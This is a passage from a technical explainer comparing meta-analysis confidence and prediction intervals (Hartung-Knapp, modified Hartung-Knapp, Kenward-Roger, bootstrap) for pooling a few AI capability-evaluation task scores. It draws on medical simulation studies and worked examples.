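Scores can also agree more closely than expected from run-to-run noise. Suppose four tasks have log-odds of −1.6, −1.5, −1.5 and −1.4, each with a standard error of 0.4. The estimate of τ is zero and q is 0.04. The Hartung-Knapp interval is (−1.63, −1.37), a third as wide as the common-effect interval of (−1.89, −1.11). The common-effect interval already assumes that the tasks are identical, which is the most favourable assumption available, so a shorter interval is hard to justify.

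With four tasks, the Hartung-Knapp interval is shorter than the normal interval whenever q is below 0.38. With three tasks, q must be below 0.21, because the t multiplier is larger. For four tasks with equal standard errors, the Hartung-Knapp interval is shorter 23% of the time if the tasks don't truly differ, and 10% of the time if τ equals the standard error.

The Hartung-Knapp interval is also often shorter than the normal one in real data. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung-Knapp modification for random-effects meta-analysis*, examined 1,376 Cochrane meta-analyses with at least three studies. With the DerSimonian-Laird estimator, it was shorter in 340 of them, and in all but ten of those the estimate of τ was zero. They had to leave out seven other meta-analyses in which two studies reported exactly the same effect, because q is then zero and the interval has no width.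 A Cochrane conference abstract about a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia is titled *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman confidence intervals can be bizarrely narrow when heterogeneity is very low*.

The juvenile arthritis data show that a small q can change the conclusion even when the Hartung-Knapp interval is wider than the normal one. Three studies compared how often a variant of the gene CCR5 occurs in patients and in the general population. Röver and colleagues report an estimated τ of zero and a q of 0.31, so √q is about 0.55. The effective multiplier is 4.30 × 0.55, or about 2.4, which makes the Hartung-Knapp interval about a fifth wider than the normal one. Both intervals exclude zero, the value for no association between the gene and the disease. If the analyst keeps the multiplier of 4.30 and doesn't shrink the standard error, the interval includes zero. The conclusion therefore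 depends on whether the three results agree because the studies are alike or by chance, and three studies are too few to tell.

### The modified interval and its cost

Knapp and Hartung proposed a remedy in 2003, in a paper on meta-regression, which relates results to features of the studies. They replaced q with

q* = max(1, q)

so that the rescaling can widen an interval but never narrow it. This is the modified Hartung-Knapp interval, and it is the one that includes zero in the arthritis example. For the four nearly identical tasks it is (−2.14, −0.86), or success rates of about 11% to 30%. The unmodified interval ran from 16% to 20%.

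There is a good argument for the limit of 1 when τ̂ is zero. The assumed variances are then the sᵢ², and the true variances can't be lower than that in the random-effects model. So if the standard errors are right, a q below 1 is due to chance. Van Aert and Jackson also think their regression argument supports a limit of this kind.

Jackson and colleagues discuss an objection to the unmodified interval that supports the same conclusion. Coverage of 95% is an average over all possible data sets, and coverage may be lower among those that give an estimate of zero. An evaluator who has just obtained that estimate knows that their data set is in this group. The reduction in coverage can be calculated for four tasks with equal standard errors.

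| Coverage when the estimate of τ is zero | True τ is zero | True τ equals the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 83% |
| Hartung-Knapp | 92% | 85% |
| Modified Hartung-Knapp | 99.9% | 98% |

The unmodified interval does slightly worse than the normal one if the tasks are truly alike and slightly better if they aren't. Jackson and colleagues likewise concluded that it does not compare badly with the normal interval in these cases. Of the three, only the modified interval is safe when real differences between tasks have gone undetected, which is the case that should worry someone ruling out a dangerous capability.

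The price is width. In the arthritis example the modified interval is 1.8 times as wide as the unmodified one.

How often the modification widens the interval depends on the estimator of τ. In the Cochrane data, it would widen 69% of the intervals with DerSimonian-Laird but 47% with Paule-Mandel, where it has an effect only if τ̂ is zero. The choice of estimator can make a large difference in a single analysis. When the runs are concentrated on tasks A and D, DerSimonian-Laird overestimates the spread and q is 0.44. The unmodified formula corrects for the overestimate, but the modification prevents this correction, and the interval grows from (−3.61, 0.63) to (−4.70, 1.71). With Paule-Mandel, the interval is (−3.67, 0.70) with or without the modification. This is a practical reason to use Paule-Mandel with the modified interval. According to Veroniki and colleagues, Knapp and Hartung recommended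 using that estimator with their method.

Hartung and Knapp tried a milder remedy, a rule that declares an effect only if the common-effect test agrees with theirs. Jackson and colleagues considered another, which reports the wider of the normal and Hartung-Knapp intervals. Schwarzer's software package *meta* offers three corrections and applies none of them by default. The first is the modification above. The second makes the same change to the standard error, but only if the Hartung-Knapp interval is narrower than the normal one. The third reports the wider of the two intervals. In the arthritis data only the first would make a difference, because the Hartung-Knapp interval is already wider than the normal one. The choice of correction can decide the result, so an evaluator's report of a "Hartung-Knapp interval" is incomplete unless it states which correction, if any, was applied.

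### The Kenward-Roger adjustment

Kenward and Roger developed their adjustment for a much larger family of models that analysts fit by REML. It makes no use of q. Instead it estimates how precisely the data determine τ², and carries that uncertainty into both the standard error and the degrees of freedom. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, give the formulas for the random-effects model. Write W₁, W₂ and W₃ for the sums of the weights, of their squares and of their cubes. Then:

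1. The expected information about τ² is I = W₂/2 − W₃/W₁ + ½(W₂/W₁)².
2. The adjusted variance of the mean is V = 1/W₁ + 2(W₃ − W₂²/W₁)/(W₁²I).
3. The degrees of freedom are ν = 2I/(V·W₂)².
4. The interval is μ̂ ± tᵥ√V, where tᵥ is the multiplier for ν degrees of freedom.

The quantity 1/√I is an approximate standard error for the estimate of τ². In the unequal version of the example it is 1.28, almost as large as the REML estimate itself, 1.29, so four tasks give a very imprecise estimate of the spread. The second term in V allows for the effect of this uncertainty on the weights. It is zero when the standard errors are equal, because the weights are then equal whatever τ is. In that case ν is exactly k − 1, and the interval for the original four tasks is again (−3.56, 0.56).

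For the unequal version, the adjustment raises the standard error from 0.63 to 0.64 and lowers the degrees of freedom from 3 to about 2.6. The multiplier becomes 3.50 and the interval is (−3.93, 0.56). The Hartung-Knapp interval with REML is (−3.70, 0.33), and neither interval supports a rule-out.

The degrees of freedom can fall much further when a few tasks carry most of the weight. If the scores in the unequal version were so close together that REML estimated τ as zero, tasks A and B would carry 94% of the weight. The formula would then give about 0.8 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of about 23, so the interval would extend 3.5 log-odds on either side of the mean. For a mean of −1.5, the interval would run from a success rate of under 1% to one of about 88%, even though the four tasks had given almost the same result.

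## How often the intervals contain the truth: simulations from 2014 to 2019

Theory gives the exact coverage of these intervals only when every task has the same standard error and true performance is normally distributed across tasks. For other cases, researchers rely on simulations.

Four simulation studies from this period cover most of the conditions that matter when combining results from a handful of AI tasks. An interval can fail for several reasons, which need different remedies: there may be few tasks, the tasks may differ greatly, some scores may be much more precise than others, or true performance may not be normally distributed.

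### Few tasks and large differences

IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, simulated sets of 2 to 20 clinical trials of a treatment with no average effect. They set I² at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 90% and generated 10,000 sets for each combination of settings. In some sets all the trials were the same size, and in others one or more trials had ten times as many patients as the rest. They estimated τ² with the DerSimonian-Laird method and recorded how often a 95% interval missed the true mean, which should happen 5% of the time.

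The ranges below are for measurements on a continuous scale, with I² between 25% and 90%.

| Interval and trial sizes | 2 trials | 3 trials | 4 trials | 5 trials | 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal sizes | 6–25% | 5.9–17.5% | 5.6–14.2% | 5.7–12.7% | 5.6–8.8% |
| Hartung-Knapp, equal sizes | 4.7–5.4% | 4.7–5.6% | 4.5–5.5% | 4.7–5.5% | 4.8–5.6% |
| Normal, one large trial | 13.8–30.9% | 13.7–22.1% | 12.6–17.3% | 11.6–14.5% | 8.5–10% |
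| Hartung-Knapp, one large trial | 6.5–9.2% | 7.1–10.7% | 5.9–10.5% | 5.3–9.9% | 5.3–8.8% |

With equal sizes, the normal interval's worst miss rates are close to the limits derived from the t distribution, which are 30% for two tasks and 12% for five. The Hartung-Knapp interval's miss rate stays near 5% throughout because, with equal sizes, it is the textbook t interval.

The normal interval fails badly only when the trials are few and heterogeneous. When I² was zero, it missed the true value less than 5% of the time. With 20 trials of equal size, it missed at most 6.6% of the time, even at the highest heterogeneity.

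A better estimate of τ² does little to improve the normal interval's coverage. Langan and colleagues compared nine estimators on sets of 2 to 100 studies, with 5,000 simulated meta-analyses per setting. The normal interval's coverage varied by up to 30 percentage points with the number of studies and by up to 20 with the heterogeneity, but by no more than 5 with the estimator. With two or three studies and an I² of 90%, its coverage fell as low as 65%. The Hartung-Knapp interval covered the true mean 94% to 96% of the time with all nine estimators. Those figures are for studies of 40 to 400 participants, so they don't include the most unequal sets.

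This comparison is somewhat more credible because Langan and colleagues had no estimator of their own to promote. They cite a review that found little consensus among 12 earlier simulation studies. In eight of the 12, the researchers recommended a method they had just proposed. Langan and colleagues recommend REML but warn against relying on any single estimate of τ² from fewer than ten studies.

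### When one task is far more precise

The Hartung-Knapp interval does worse when one large trial is combined with several small ones (bottom row of the table). In the worst cases, mostly those with moderate heterogeneity, it missed the true value roughly twice as often.

Suppose, for example, that the true τ is 0.45. One task has a standard error of 0.20, and three others, with about a tenth as many runs each, have standard errors of 0.63. If the evaluator knew τ, the first task would get 45% of the weight. But the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of τ is zero in about 35% of such evaluations, and the first task then gets 77%.

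The pooled mean is then close to the result of a single task. In these evaluations it typically misses the true mean by about 0.35, while the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.18. The rescaling factor q doesn't correct this. The precise task largely determines the weighted mean, so it is always close to it, and the other three tasks are so noisy that their distance from the mean looks like chance. Whenever this estimate of τ is zero, q is below 1, so the correction shortens the interval. In those evaluations, the Hartung-Knapp interval contains the true mean only about 73% of the time, and the modified interval about 89%.

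The problem is smaller when heterogeneity is either very low or very high. If the tasks don't differ at all, the precise task should get most of the weight. If they differ greatly, τ² makes up most of every task's variance, so the weights are nearly equal however many runs each task has.

Partlett and Riley found this pattern in simulations with REML. They used 3, 5, 7, 10 or 100 studies and 10,000 meta-analyses per setting, which makes a coverage near 95% accurate to about 0.4 percentage points. With five studies, one of them ten times as large as the others, the coverage of the Hartung-Knapp interval depended on the ratio of τ² to the typical squared standard error:

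| τ² relative to the noise variance | Normal | Hartung-Knapp | Modified Hartung-Knapp |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 91.8% | 92.1% | 98.0% |
| One half | 86.2% | 90.2% | 95.0% |
| Equal | 85.0% | 90.7% | 93.6% |
| Ten times | 87.2% | 94.2% | 94.5% |

Coverage can be too low even when heterogeneity is high. Partlett and Riley also simulated mixtures of large and small studies. With τ² at ten times the typical noise variance, the Hartung-Knapp interval covered the true mean 85.3% of the time with three studies and 90.8% with five. The modified interval reached only 88.3% and 92.1%. In the same mixtures, a bias-corrected interval that Sidik and Jonkman proposed as a more robust alternative did worse than the normal one. It covered the true mean 66.2% of the time with three studies and still only 80.5% with 100.

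Unequal precision is common in medicine. IntHout and colleagues cite a sample of 186 Cochrane reviews in which the largest trial was typically five times the size of the smallest. Reviewers can't choose the size of the trials they combine, but evaluators of AI models can choose how many times to run each task. If an evaluator runs a cheap hacking exercise 500 times and a laboratory procedure eight times, the last few hundred runs of the exercise add little and can make the interval for the pooled mean less trustworthy.

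### The price of the modified interval

Röver and colleagues repeated the simulation design of IntHout and colleagues with 2 to 11 studies and added the modified interval, which replaces q with 1 whenever q is below 1. The three estimators of τ² they tried gave almost the same results. The unmodified interval worked well when the studies were equal in size but lost coverage when they were unequal, especially when there were few of them. The modified interval never missed the true value much more than 5% of the time, but with few studies it often missed far less than that.

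The modified interval contains the truth more often than it should because it corrects for the same problem twice. Scores sometimes lie close together by chance, which makes the standard error far too small, and the large t multiplier compensates for this. The modification replaces the smallest standard errors with larger ones but keeps the same multiplier.

The effect is greatest when tasks barely differ, because q then falls below 1 most often. For three equally precise studies, Partlett and Riley found that the modified interval had a coverage of 96.8% when τ² was ten times the noise variance, 99.8% when the two were equal and 100% when τ² was a tenth of the noise variance. Langan and colleagues similarly found that the simpler interval, which uses the t multiplier without rescaling, had a coverage close to 100% in many settings with fewer than 20 studies.

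In the simulations by Röver and colleagues, the modification widened an average of 61% of the intervals computed with the DerSimonian-Laird estimator, ranging from 31% to 82% across settings. They recommend it anyway when studies are few and differ in precision. For an evaluator, the excess coverage means fewer false rule-outs but more inconclusive results.

The Kenward-Roger interval is even more conservative. It was the only one whose coverage stayed at or above 95%, apart from small simulation error, when large and small studies were mixed. But when one of three or five studies was large and τ² was no greater than the noise variance, its coverage was 100%, a sign that the intervals were very wide.

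Partlett and Riley show how wide the intervals can be, using seven trials of blood pressure drugs with 172 to 6,991 patients each. Blood pressure before treatment should differ little between the groups, and the pooled difference was 0.04.

| Interval | Before treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | (−0.36, 0.45) | (−10.28, −7.56) |
| Hartung-Knapp | (−0.37, 0.46) | (−10.68, −7.16) |
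| Modified Hartung-Knapp | (−0.46, 0.55) | (−10.68, −7.16) |
| Kenward-Roger | (−1.27, 1.36) | (−11.26, −6.58) |

Before treatment, I² was 17% and the Kenward-Roger interval was about three times as wide as the Hartung-Knapp interval. After treatment, I² was 69% and the Kenward-Roger interval was only about 1.3 times as wide. The modified and unmodified Hartung-Knapp intervals were identical after treatment because q was not below 1.

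### Rare successes and lopsided distributions

All of these intervals treat each score as normally distributed with a known standard error. That assumption is poor when successes are rare. Langan and colleagues simulated trials in which about 5% of patients had the event of interest, and the coverage of the Hartung-Knapp interval fell as low as 85%. Many trials had no events in one group, so the researchers had to add 0.5 to the counts to compute a log-odds ratio.

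The same problem arises when an AI model succeeds on a task 5% of the time. In 20 attempts, it has a 36% chance of failing every one, which would make the log-odds of its observed success rate minus infinity. Statistical models that use the counts directly avoid the need to add 0.5 to them.

The simulations also drew the true effects from a normal distribution. IntHout and colleagues cite work by Kontopantelis and Reeves in which the Hartung-Knapp interval kept 94% coverage with other distributions, provided the heterogeneity was slight. With larger heterogeneity, the permutation method did better, but four or five tasks are too few for it. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) write in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, that researchers have not widely studied how much the assumed shape of the distribution matters.

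The shape of the distribution across tasks could matter a great deal for dangerous capabilities, where a model may be weak on most tasks and strong on a few. Suppose its true success rate is 12% (−2 in log-odds) on 90% of tasks and 88% (+2) on the other 10%. The mean log-odds across all tasks is −1.6. Four randomly chosen tasks will include no task it is strong on 66% of the time. The four scores are then similar, and the interval is short and centred near −2.

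| Standard error of each task | Coverage of Hartung-Knapp | Coverage of modified Hartung-Knapp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 81% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 56% |
| Close to 0 | 34% | 34% |

Nearly all the intervals that miss the true mean lie below it, so they understate the capability. More runs make the coverage worse because they reduce the noise, and only the noise made the intervals wide enough to reach the true mean. No interval in this section can fix this, since the four scores don't show that the model is strong on other tasks. The evaluator would need more tasks, or a reason to expect the model to be strong on particular ones.

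### Two tasks

With two tasks of equal precision, the Hartung-Knapp interval extends 6.35 times the gap between the two scores on either side of their mean. Suppose the mean is −1.5 and each standard error is 0.4. The interval runs from a success rate of 11% to 30% if the scores are 0.1 apart, and from under 0.1% to over 99% if they are 1.0 apart. Coverage is still 95% on average, but the width depends entirely on the gap between the two scores, which is partly due to chance.

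The alternatives are no better. The modified interval sets a minimum width but keeps the very large t multiplier, so for the scores that are 0.1 apart it runs from about 0.6% to 89%. The normal interval is narrow enough to be useful, but IntHout and colleagues found that it missed the true mean between 14% and 31% of the time when one trial was ten times the size of the other.

Röver and colleagues describe the case of two studies as effectively unsolved. An analyst has to estimate both a mean and a spread from two noisy numbers, and must choose between too many errors and almost no power to conclude anything. A better estimator of τ² can't help, since the usual ones all give the same value for two studies. Jackson and colleagues found that the estimate was zero in 382 of 602 Cochrane meta-analyses with two studies. Röver and colleagues suggest using outside evidence about the likely size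 of τ.

### Which interval should be the default

IntHout and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using the normal interval with the DerSimonian-Laird estimator and make Hartung-Knapp the standard. They compared the two methods on 689 Cochrane meta-analyses of at least three trials. The normal interval gave a statistically significant result in 315 of them, and 79 of these were no longer significant with Hartung-Knapp. Only 14 went from non-significant to significant.

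The changes were most common where the normal interval had been least reliable in the simulations. In meta-analyses with at most five trials, where the largest trial was more than five times the size of the smallest, 27 of 50 significant results were no longer significant. The true effects are unknown, so nobody can tell how many of the 27 were false.

One of their examples pools five trials of zinc for the common cold. The normal interval for the effect on symptoms was (−0.77, −0.02), which suggests a benefit, but the Hartung-Knapp interval was (−1.02, 0.24), which includes zero. In another example, with ten leukaemia trials, the estimated τ was zero and the two intervals were almost identical.

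Critics of Hartung-Knapp object that its intervals are too short when q is small. Jackson and colleagues largely support the method but set out this and other objections. With few studies, q varies a lot between data sets, so an analyst can't predict what the correction will do. Once analysts accept one correction, they may also want another to repair it, and the list of methods to choose from grows.

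The strict reply is that coverage defines a confidence interval, so a short interval with the right coverage is a good one. Jackson and colleagues don't think this is enough, because users also expect an interval to be sensible for their particular data. They still conclude that the case for Hartung-Knapp as the default "remains strong", and they advise analysts to report the normal random-effects interval beside it.

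The opposite objection is that the intervals are uselessly wide. Deeks and colleagues give an example of three studies that all favour a treatment, with an I² of 90%. The Hartung-Knapp interval includes both large benefit and large harm, and they warn that relying on it could lead doctors to dismiss an effective treatment. They suggest the normal interval might be better here, although it is likely to be too narrow.

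Their chapter cites simulations by Röver and colleagues for the claim that Hartung-Knapp intervals can be too wide when studies are few. But in those simulations, the modified interval was the one with excess coverage. The unmodified interval had about the right coverage when studies were equal in size and too little when they were unequal. It is wide because three or four scores leave a lot of uncertainty about τ, which a shorter interval would understate.

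With few tasks, however, a Hartung-Knapp interval is less likely than a normal interval to lie entirely below the bar. If the true mean and τ were exactly the values estimated in the original four-task example, −1.5 and 1.23, a Hartung-Knapp interval from four new tasks would lie entirely below the bar only 36% of the time, compared with 66% for the normal interval. With eight tasks, the Hartung-Knapp interval would do so about 80% of the time.

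Cochrane currently recommends the Hartung-Knapp interval when the estimate of τ² is above zero and there are more than two studies, and the normal interval in all other cases. Its RevMan software uses the normal interval by default but prompts users to switch when both conditions are met. For two or three studies, Deeks and colleagues also advise comparing the results of both methods.

For four equally precise tasks, this rule barely reduces coverage, which is about 97% if the tasks don't differ and 94.5% if τ equals the noise. The rule works poorly with two tasks, where it always gives the normal interval. It also works poorly when precision is unequal, because a zero estimate of τ then leads the evaluator to use the normal interval just when one task has too much weight.

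Evaluators should also be wary of applying the argument about three studies to capability tests. In medicine, the concern is that a wide interval will deny patients a treatment that works. If three tasks all fall below a capability threshold, the same reasoning would favour the narrower normal interval, which rules the capability out. In Partlett and Riley's simulations with three equal studies and high heterogeneity, that interval missed the true mean 18% of the time, and about half of those misses would understate the capability.

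In *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a tutorial for people writing medical reviews, Brini and Leung (2026) strongly recommend Hartung-Knapp as the primary method. For extremely small meta-analyses, they suggest a qualitative summary or a REML analysis. REML alone doesn't solve the problem, because the normal intervals that missed the true value 18% of the time in Partlett and Riley's simulations used it.

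For three to five tasks measured with similar precision, the simulations support using the ordinary Hartung-Knapp interval. If precision differs between tasks and wrongly ruling out a capability would be the worse mistake, they support using the modified one. The evaluator should choose between the two intervals before seeing the scores.

The table below gives the coverage of each 95% interval. In the second column, a large spread means τ² is ten times the typical noise variance, a moderate spread means the two are equal, and a small spread means τ² is a tenth of the noise variance. The rows for three and five tasks come from Partlett and Riley. The row for two tasks comes from IntHout and colleagues, with the modified interval from Röver and colleagues. The last row is for the invented model that is strong on one task in ten, with standard errors of 0.4.

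| Tasks and precision | Spread between tasks | Normal | Hartung-Knapp | Modified Hartung-Knapp | Kenward-Roger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, one far more precise | I² of 25–90% | 69–86% | 91–94% | close to 100% | not tested |
| 3, equal | small | 94% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 3, equal | large | 82% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| 5, equal | large | 88% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| 3, one far more precise | moderate | 79% | 89% | 97% | 100% |
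| 5, one far more precise | moderate | 85% | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| 3, mixed | large | 74% | 85% | 88% | 95% |
| 5, mixed | large | 84% | 91% | 92% | 96% |
| 4, equal | lopsided | 71% | 81% | 94% | 94% |

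## Predicting the result on a new task: intervals from 2009 to 2026

The intervals so far have all been for the pooled mean, but people who misuse an AI model attempt particular tasks, and an evaluator will have run few of those, if any. Even if the 18% average in the four-task example were exact, the model would do much better on some untested tasks and much worse on others.

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true result on a new task from the same population. Higgins and colleagues proposed the standard version in 2009, in the same paper where they warned against reporting only the mean. They considered prediction the most important aim of a random-effects analysis, because people review past research to apply it to future cases.

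### The 2009 interval

Write θₙₑw for the true performance on the new task. It differs from the estimated mean μ̂ because tasks vary around μ, and because μ̂ is itself uncertain:

θₙₑw ~ N(μ, τ²)

μ̂ ~ N(μ, SE²)

The new task is independent of the old ones, so the variances add up:

θₙₑw − μ̂ ~ N(0, τ² + SE²)

If the evaluator knew τ, 1.96 times the square root of this variance would give an exact 95% interval. Higgins and colleagues put in the estimate of τ and took a larger multiplier from the t distribution to allow for the error in it:

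μ̂ ± tₖ₋₂ × √(τ̂² + SE²)

For the four tasks, τ̂² is 1.52 and SE² is 0.42, so the square root of their sum is 1.39. With two degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 4.30 and the interval is about (−7.5, 4.5).

The choice of k − 2 degrees of freedom has little theory behind it. Higgins and colleagues called it a compromise between earlier suggestions for the mean, which ranged from k − 4 to k − 1. It works with as few as three studies and is more cautious than the k − 1 that would apply if analysts could observe the true effects. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) describes the choice as "relatively arbitrary".

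There is a good case for k − 1 when tasks are equally precise and differ greatly. The score on the next task then comes from the same normal distribution as the k scores already in hand, and the textbook interval for it is exact:

ȳ ± tₖ₋₁ × S√(1 + 1/k)

This predicts a score, not true performance, but the two are nearly the same when run-to-run noise is small. Using k − 2 degrees of freedom then gives too much coverage: 99.4% with three tasks, 97.7% with four and 96.7% with five. With k − 1, the 2009 formula gives (−5.9, 2.9) for the example.

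The choice matters most with three tasks, where k − 2 leaves one degree of freedom and the multiplier is 12.7. If the evaluator had only tasks A, B and C, the interval would run from a success rate of under one in a million to over 99.99%. The interval can't be calculated with two tasks, because k − 2 is then zero.

### Reading so wide an interval

In success rates, the four-task interval runs from 0.06% to 99% with two degrees of freedom and from 0.3% to 95% with three. It is this wide mostly because four scores give little information about how much tasks vary, though a decision-maker might take the width as a sign that the model could be very dangerous. The top of the range is also far less likely than the middle.

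The chance that a new task is at or above the bar is easier to use. The earlier figure of one in nine (11%) was calculated as if the estimates of μ and τ were exact. It rises to 18% using the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and to 20% with two. Such figures depend heavily on the method. In Kronthaler and Held's example of seven trials of corticosteroids for COVID-19, the estimated chance that the treatment would fail to reduce deaths in a new setting was 9% with the 2009 method and 26% with their own, which allows more fully for uncertainty about τ.

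Testing more tasks would narrow the prediction interval only as far as the real spread between tasks, while an interval for the mean would keep shrinking towards zero width. If the example's estimates were exactly right, the prediction interval would still run from 2% to 71% with unlimited tasks. An evaluator could then show that the average result is below the threshold, but not that the results on nearly all tasks are below it.

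With few tasks, the interval often includes the bar even when there is very little danger. Suppose the true mean were −4 (a success rate of 1.8%) and τ were still 1.23. Fewer than one task in 1,000 would reach the bar, but the interval from four tasks, with k − 2 degrees of freedom, would include it about 70% of the time. An interval that includes the bar is therefore weak evidence of danger.

### Letting the spread vary

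The 2009 interval uses one estimate of τ and relies on the multiplier to cover the error in it. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, instead try many values of τ. They draw these from a confidence distribution, which combines the confidence intervals for τ² at every level into one distribution and needs no prior. Their parametric bootstrap works like this:

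1. Draw a value of τ² from its confidence distribution, which comes from the exact distribution of Cochran's Q.
2. Recompute the weights, the pooled mean and the Hartung-Knapp standard error with that value.
3. Simulate a new task by adding to the mean a normal draw with standard deviation τ, and subtracting the standard error times a draw from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the simulated tasks.

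For the four equally precise tasks, the first step amounts to drawing W from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom and setting τ² to 5.04/W − 0.16, or to zero if that is negative. A W of 3 gives the usual estimate of 1.52, while a W of 1 gives 4.88 and a W of 8 gives 0.47. The simulated tasks therefore come from populations with very different amounts of variation between tasks.

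Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, change the later steps. For each τ², they draw the mean from a normal distribution with the matching standard error, then draw the new task's result around that mean.

The ensemble interval, which Wang and Lee proposed in 2019, avoids assuming a normal spread. It pulls each score towards the mean so that the adjusted scores have roughly the variance τ²:

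θᵢ* = μ̂ + √(τ̂²/(τ̂² + sᵢ²)) × (yᵢ − μ̂)

It then takes the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the adjusted scores as the ends of the interval. With four tasks, the interval can't extend beyond the lowest and highest adjusted scores. That is a serious defect, because a fifth task has a 40% chance of falling outside the range of the first four. If the estimate of τ is zero, the interval shrinks to a single number.

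| Method | Interval for the four tasks | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula, k − 2 | (−7.5, 4.5) | 0.06% to 99% |
| 2009 formula, k − 1 | (−5.9, 2.9) | 0.3% to 95% |
| 2009 formula, normal multiplier | (−4.2, 1.2) | 1.4% to 77% |
| Parametric bootstrap | (−6.1, 3.1) | 0.2% to 96% |
| Noma and Schwarzer | (−6.1, 3.1) | 0.2% to 96% |
| Ensemble (widest possible) | (−2.8, 0.0) | 6% to 50% |

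The newer methods matter more when studies differ in precision or heterogeneity is modest. Nagashima and colleagues simulated 25,000 meta-analyses per setting. When the studies had very unequal precision, the 2009 interval contained the new result about 90% of the time. The bootstrap interval stayed close to 95%, and its lowest coverage in those simulations was 93.6%, with three studies and very little heterogeneity. Noma and Schwarzer found that the older formulas performed worst with five studies and a small or moderate τ². Their own interval covered the new result at least as often as the bootstrap interval and was usually a little wider.

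These teams tested their own methods, but Kronthaler and Held, who were proposing a different one, also found that the bootstrap performed well. In their simulations, the 2009 interval's coverage was too high with three studies and too low with five to 50 when heterogeneity made up 30% or 60% of the variance. At 90%, its coverage was good with five or more studies, which broadly matches what Partlett and Riley found for large heterogeneity and similar study sizes. The 2009 formula is therefore fairly well suited to AI tasks that are very unlike one another but have similar numbers of runs.

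Bayesian prediction intervals also let τ vary, but they need a prior distribution for it. *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2019) tested 11 priors meant to add no information, and none kept accurate coverage with fewer than ten studies.

### Average coverage and the coverage of one interval

A 95% prediction interval has to cover 95% of the population of tasks only on average over many evaluations. The interval from a single evaluation might cover all of the population or half of it. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues studied this difference in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*.

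They tested the bootstrap, the ensemble interval and six versions of the 2009 formula in 3,024 simulated scenarios, which combined nine study counts from 3 to 100, eight arrangements of study size, seven values of τ² and six shapes for the distribution of true effects. In each scenario they generated 5,000 meta-analyses, or 1,000 for the bootstrap because it was slow. For every interval they calculated the share of the true distribution that lay inside it. Earlier simulations had recorded only whether the interval contained one new effect.

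Average coverage agreed with the earlier work. For the 2009 formula with a t multiplier, it was nearly 100% with three studies and fell below 95% as studies were added. It was close to 95% again by 15 studies when I² was 71%, but still two or three percentage points short with 100 studies when I² was 33%. The bootstrap's average coverage stayed near 95% throughout.

Mátrai and colleagues plotted the coverage of individual intervals for 5, 10, 30 and 100 studies. With five studies and an I² of 71%, about 60% of the bootstrap intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, and a few covered only 20% to 60%. Hardly any covered close to 95%. The pattern was similar, though less extreme, with 10 and 30 studies. Most intervals covered about 95% only when there were 100 studies and high heterogeneity.

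The same thing happens with four equally precise tasks and negligible noise, where the k − 1 interval covers exactly 95% of tasks on average. About 60% of such intervals contain more than 99% of all tasks, and about 8% contain less than 80%. As with intervals for the mean, the ones that contain too few tasks come from evaluations in which the four tasks happened to give similar results.

Intervals can also be too narrow when the estimate of τ is zero. The 2009 formula then reduces to an interval for the mean, which with 30 studies extends only 0.37 standard errors of a single study to either side. In the scenario with an I² of 33%, the true τ was 0.71 of those standard errors, and many intervals from 30 studies covered only about 40% of the true effects. With five studies, the larger multiplier and the less certain mean make the interval wide enough to compensate for the zero estimate. According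 to the study's preprint, the coverage of individual intervals from the 2009 formula at low heterogeneity still differed from 95% by about ten percentage points on average with 30 studies.

In the study's medical example, seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine gave an average improvement of 3.57 points on a depression scale, with a 95% interval of 2.17 to 4.97. The bootstrap prediction interval ran from an improvement of 8.1 points to a worsening of 0.94. In simulations of similar data, the bootstrap intervals covered about 94% of true effects on average, but half of them covered around 99% or more. The possible worsening may therefore reflect the small number of trials more than any real harm.

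Mátrai and colleagues advise against presenting a prediction interval with fewer than 15 studies, or fewer than 30 if I² is below 50%. Cochrane's handbook allows one with five or more studies. Nagashima and colleagues consider their interval valid with three or more, which is true of its average coverage. Under the stricter advice, an evaluator with four tasks would report the four scores and no prediction interval. Leaving out the interval loses little, since it would include the bar in most cases. But if the evaluator reports a rule-out based on the mean, the interval is a useful warning that the rule-out doesn't extend to the next task.

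### If the spread is not normal, or the new task is different

Mátrai and colleagues found that skewed or two-peaked distributions of true effects barely changed the average coverage. However, average coverage can be close to nominal even when most intervals miss the tasks that matter, which are those the model is strong on. The invented model is strong on one task in ten, so 66% of the time the four tasks include none of its strong ones. The prediction interval then almost never reaches the strong tasks, but it still covers the other 90% of the population. In the remaining evaluations it covers practically everything, so the average coverage is about 93%, close to the nominal figure.

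Some conclusions don't require assuming a normal distribution. Higgins and colleagues mention Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at least 95% of true effects lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean, whatever the distribution's shape. If the example's estimates are taken as exact, that range is 0.1% to 98%, which they would call impractically wide. Assuming only exchangeability gives a more useful result. If a new task is as likely as each of the four tested tasks to be the model's best, there is a one in five chance that the model does better on it than on all four. The evaluator would need 19 tested tasks to reduce that chance to 5%.

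Exchangeability is doubtful when evaluators leave out tasks because they are secret or hazardous. Higgins and colleagues apply the prediction only to a new study similar enough to have qualified for the analysis, and a classified weapons task might not meet that condition.

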